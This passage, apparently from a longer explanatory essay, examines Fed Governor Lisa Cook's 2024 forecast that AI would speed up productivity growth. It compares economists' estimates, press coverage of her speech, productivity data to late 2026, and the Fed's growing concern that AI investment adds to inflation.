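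In May 2026, Cook (2026) said in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that businesses were adopting AI at an increasing rate, but many had not yet used it to change how they organize work. In a Fed survey, the vast majority of small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs. Many businesses told Cook they expected fundamental changes.

By then Cook was also more worried about jobs. In Toronto in 2023, she had thought AI was more likely to increase the demand for knowledge workers than reduce it. In February 2026, she warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026) that workers might lose jobs before AI created new ones, citing weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent college graduates. The overall unemployment rate was still only 4.3 percent, and in September she saw limited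 evidence of widespread disruption, according to Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*.

This order of events would be awkward for the Fed, which usually responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates to encourage spending and hiring. Cook warned in February that this might not work if AI had caused the unemployment. Cheaper borrowing doesn't give a displaced coder the skills for a different job, and the extra spending could raise inflation.

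### Could the lag be shorter this time?

In Toronto, Cook gave two reasons to hope for a shorter delay. The time between a technology's invention and its adoption has fallen substantially since the 19th century, and the world already had an enormous stock of computers and networks when AI arrived. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because generative AI has been adopted quickly, yet firms still have most of the reorganization ahead of them.

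A better reason is that AI, unlike the dynamo, can help with the reorganization itself. Cook said in her May 2026 speech that financial firms were using AI coding tools to update old software and connect separate systems. That is much of what a company with scattered data needs to do.

Weak productivity growth is consistent with the lag argument, but also with AI having little effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged a similar possibility in 2018, that the hopes for current technology were unfounded. More surveys of how many people use AI won't settle which explanation is right. It would be more informative to see software companies release much more software, rather than just write more code, or to see firms that have reorganized around AI pull ahead of similar firms that merely use it. If the lag is getting shorter, older firms that adopt AI should also recover from their initial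 losses faster than the manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied.

Cook still expects the gains, but she hasn't become more certain about when they will come. Irwin reported that in late September 2026 she predicted they would modestly reduce inflation "within the next few years". Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* that on 1 October, two years after the Atlanta speech, Cook said she worried about when the gains would arrive.

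## How firm was the forecast, how was it reported, and what has happened since?

In one sentence near the end of the speech, Cook said she anticipated "an acceleration in productivity grounded in the impressive advances in AI". She immediately added that this forecast was very uncertain, and she gave no number or date. By "acceleration" she presumably meant growth faster than the 1.5 percent a year since the early 2000s, because she had talked earlier about AI lifting productivity out of a period of low growth.

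Near the start of the speech, Cook acknowledged that nobody yet knew how large AI's effects would be, which workers and firms would feel them most, how much productivity would rise or how long it would take. Her forecast therefore gave only a direction, and it is hard to think of anything that could prove it wrong within five years. If growth stays slow, the lags may just be long. Fast growth wouldn't prove her right either, because she predicted that AI would cause the acceleration, and productivity also speeds up for other reasons, such as recovery from a bad year.

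Cook was even more tentative about inflation. She said faster productivity growth, if it came, could help restrain inflation in the long run, and she ended by saying she hoped it would be a "counterweight to inflation".

Cook attributed the uncertainty partly to how people invent, spread and adapt new technologies, and partly to government policy. She favored research and development, advanced education, worker training and legal protection for intellectual property. She also wanted more kinds of people to found startups and do research, and policymakers to watch whether the advantages of established firms would weaken competition. She asked for a consensus on the benefits and drawbacks of regulation covering privacy, payment for training data, bias and fraud.

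The Fed controls almost none of this, and some of it involves tradeoffs that Cook didn't resolve. For example, if AI developers have to pay for every book they use in training, writers have more reason to write, but AI costs more to develop.

### How large might the gain be?

By then, economists had published widely differing estimates. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would take over or assist by the average saving on that work. About 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He put the average cost saving at about 14 percent, based on experiments with writers and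 customer support agents.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel instead based their estimates in *AI and Growth* (2024) on earlier technologies. They estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points over a decade if it does as much for productivity as computers and the internet did around 2000, and by 1.3 points if it does as much as electricity did in the 1920s.

Cook's forecast is consistent with both Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity and the higher one from Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI would raise annual productivity growth from 1.5 percent to about 1.6 percent, a change the Fed could ignore. Aghion and Bunel's implies growth of 2.3 to 2.8 percent, in which case pay could grow around a percentage point faster each year without adding to inflation.

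Much of the disagreement is about what to put into the calculation. Aghion and Bunel also tried Acemoglu's formula with other published figures for exposure and cost savings, and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Acemoglu's calculation mostly leaves out new products and faster scientific research, where Cook saw some of AI's greatest promise. A historical comparison, on the other hand, assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, which is the point in dispute.

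Later estimates were still far apart. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by 1.5 percent in total by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's figure. The AI company Anthropic estimated that year that the models then available could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. It later cut this to roughly 1 point to allow for tasks that its model Claude gets wrong. Anthropic's estimate deserves extra caution because the company sells AI and relied on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without help.

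### The press coverage

The reports on the Atlanta speech were short and mostly summarized it, but they emphasized quite different things. Bloomberg's *Fed’s Cook Sees AI Boosting Productivity, How Much Still Unclear* (2024) came closest to Cook's own emphasis, opening with the forecast and its uncertainty before turning to what faster productivity growth could mean for wages and inflation.

CFO Dive, which writes for finance executives, opened by reporting that AI and other recent technology had yet to show signs of lifting productivity. That isn't quite what Cook said. In a sentence that CFO Dive quoted, she called recent productivity growth modest and said it already included gains from some types of AI. But CFO Dive also gave her 2.7 percent figure for the latest year and more context than the others. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had said the day before that it was "way too early"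 to tell whether the faster growth would last. Bostic told the conference that many companies were only "toe-dipping" in AI.

*Fed Governor Cook urges caution on near-term AI productivity boost*, published by the AI news site The Decoder, would have given readers a gloomier impression. It contrasted Cook with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had recently written that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. The two did differ in tone, but the article mentioned only AI's potential to raise productivity and left out Cook's forecast that growth would accelerate. It also quoted her as saying "I hope future productivity gains will help counter inflation". The Fed's published text has about the same meaning but different wording, and is the better one to quote.

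The American Bankers Association's magazine, ABA Banking Journal, focused on regulation. Its headline, *Fed's Cook calls for consensus in AI regulation* (2024), suggests that Cook wanted everyone to agree on rules for AI. She had asked for agreement on the benefits and costs of regulation, which might lead to fewer rules. The magazine printed her whole sentence, so a careful reader could notice the difference. It also reported that she expected a substantial effect on "U.S. and global markets", but she had said labor markets, and a banker could easily have assumed the phrase meant financial markets. Still, it was the only one of these outlets to quote her line about "long and variable lags".

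The law firm Orrick published a two-paragraph digest, *Fed’s Cook delivers remarks regarding artificial intelligence* (2024), three days later. It covers adoption, uncertainty and the cost of adapting AI to a business, but not inflation, which was Cook's reason as a central banker for giving the speech.

### Productivity since the speech

Two years later, productivity is growing faster than the long-run average Cook cited but more slowly than when she spoke. It grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is below the 2.7 percent Cook cited (now about 3.2 percent after revisions) and equal to the average since 1947.

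The headlines in November 2026 were more dramatic. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) used the annual rate, which is how much output per hour would rise if it grew at the same pace for a year. Output per hour actually rose about 0.9 percent during the quarter. Since the full-year increase was 2.1 percent, output per hour must have grown at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. In manufacturing, the third-quarter rate was 0.3 percent.

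Nobody knows how much of this growth is due to AI. According to the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?*, most economy-wide studies have found limited evidence of a significant effect so far, and even firms that find AI useful have seen little sign of transformative gains.

A rough calculation shows why the effect is so hard to find. Workers were using generative AI during 5.3 percent of work hours in August 2026. If they got a third more done in those hours than they would have without it, output per hour across the economy would be about 1.8 percent higher, or roughly 0.5 percentage points a year since ChatGPT came out. That is most of the gap between 1.5 and 2.1 percent. If they got only a tenth more done, AI's contribution would be between 0.1 and 0.2 points a year, which is smaller than a routine revision to the data. Both estimates assume that workers turn all the time they save into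 extra output. But they also leave out AI that runs without a worker operating it, and official statistics miss some of firms' investment in data and new processes.

In May 2026, Cook was still optimistic about growth. She said that productivity growth over the past year had exceeded its pre-pandemic average and that she expected AI to boost it further. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, also votes on interest rates. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026), he made the more cautious point that understanding structural changes as they happen is one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers.

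### From counterweight to inflation risk

In Atlanta, Cook mentioned the rapidly rising spending on data centers and imported chips only once, as a sign that AI would become more widely used. That spending later became her main worry about AI and inflation.

The problem is timing. A company that builds a data center hires electricians and buys electrical equipment straight away, competing with people who want to build hospitals or houses. Any productivity gain comes only after the data center opens and its customers learn to use it well. In the meantime, demand for workers and materials rises, but output doesn't rise much.

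Cook still thought in July 2025 that AI could lower inflation, but she said it could "boost prices in the interim" if firms invested heavily to adopt it.

The next month, she told a panel at the Boston Fed that policymakers shouldn't count on AI to cancel out the effects of their other decisions, according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation*. She said the gains might not come fast enough to offset an inflationary trade policy. She didn't name a policy, but President Trump was advocating higher tariffs at the time, and members of his administration often talked about the gains from AI. She also said that AI companies thought the productivity gains might arrive much sooner, because many businesses had frozen their long-term investments over economic uncertainty but were going ahead with AI.

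By February 2026, Cook was suggesting that AI investment might have raised the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps the economy at full employment without adding to inflation. For example, if the Fed's rate is 4 percent and the neutral rate is 3 percent, the Fed is holding back spending by keeping its rate one percentage point above neutral. If AI investment has raised the neutral rate to 3.5 percent, the same policy is only half as restrictive. Cook thought the increase could reverse once firms had realized more of the productivity gains.

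By May, companies had announced plans for more than $1.5 trillion of data centers, equal to about 5 percent of a year's US output, but had carried out only a small part of those plans. Cook pointed to sharply higher prices for chips, other high-tech equipment and software, and to faster wage growth in specialized construction trades. Electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent in a year.

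Cook attributed the recent increase in inflation primarily to gasoline, though, not AI. Gasoline had become more expensive because of the conflict in Iran, and prices overall had risen an estimated 3.8 percent over the year to April. More expensive electricity has a small direct effect on inflation. If households spend 2 percent of their budgets on electricity, a 5 percent increase in its price adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation, and data centers can't account for all of that increase. AI matters more for inflation if competition for workers and energy raises costs throughout the economy, or if firms and workers get used to high inflation and build it into prices and pay.

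Cook said in May that she expected inflation to start falling again without a rate increase, but that she was prepared to raise rates if it didn't fall soon enough. Inflation was down to 3.4 percent in August, still well above the Fed's 2 percent goal. In September, the committee voted unanimously to raise its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase in three years. Saphir reported that the aim was a "timelier" return to the goal.

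By 28 September, when she spoke at Oakland Tech Week, Cook put the announced investment at $2 trillion, most of it still unspent, and noted that AI-driven gains in share prices were encouraging people to spend more. She predicted the modest disinflation "within the next few years", but not in time to offset the broader price pressures she expected later in 2026. She also said, as Irwin reported, that the Fed should generally not respond if only chips and software get more expensive, because its tools are too blunt for a single industry and supply should eventually catch up. Higher costs for energy and construction workers concerned her more, because businesses throughout the economy need both.

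Even then, raising interest rates is an awkward remedy. Cook had pointed out in February that AI investment was soaring despite fairly high rates, so a further increase might stop home building before it stopped data center construction.

On 1 October, Cook called AI's upward pressure on inflation one of her main concerns for 2027. She also questioned the usual practice of ignoring temporary supply problems, such as a jump in the price of oil. These problems had become more frequent and their effects had lasted surprisingly long, so she thought the best response might now be different. The traditional argument for ignoring them is that higher interest rates can't produce more oil but can put people out of work.

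The labor-cost part of Cook's Atlanta argument may be holding up better than her hope about inflation. Unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That is what she wanted to see, but this is only one quarter, and the bureau's estimate of labor costs for 2024 turned out to be far too low. If the new figure survives revision, rising labor costs did not keep inflation above the Fed's goal that quarter. Faster productivity growth would then be a slow and indirect remedy for inflation caused by oil and a shortage of electricians.

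### What other Fed officials think

Cook's concern has recently become common at the Fed. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reported that officials increasingly treat the investment boom as a lasting source of inflation. In June, *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation* (Saphir, 2026) reported that Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, blamed the rise in inflation on tariffs, energy and food rather than AI. Daly thought AI could push prices down over five to ten years, which was too far away to matter much for interest rates now.

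Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, took a position close to Cook's in a speech on 13 November. EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) quotes him as saying AI could raise the economy's productive capacity "substantially but gradually". He considered the size and timing of the gains uncertain, but said investment in AI was already putting pressure on resources and prices.

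Williams had raised a related point in May, as Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026) reported. He argued that people usually take a while to realize that productivity growth has picked up for good, so at first the economy behaves as if the improvement were temporary. With AI, investors and technology companies seem to have done the opposite. They are already spending because they expect gains that have barely appeared in the data, which helps explain why the inflation has come first.

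Kevin Warsh, the chair, has been more hopeful about AI and inflation. But at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August 2026, he too asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "and if so, when?" He has appointed a task force to study what AI means for monetary policy and wants its recommendations by the end of the year. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic.
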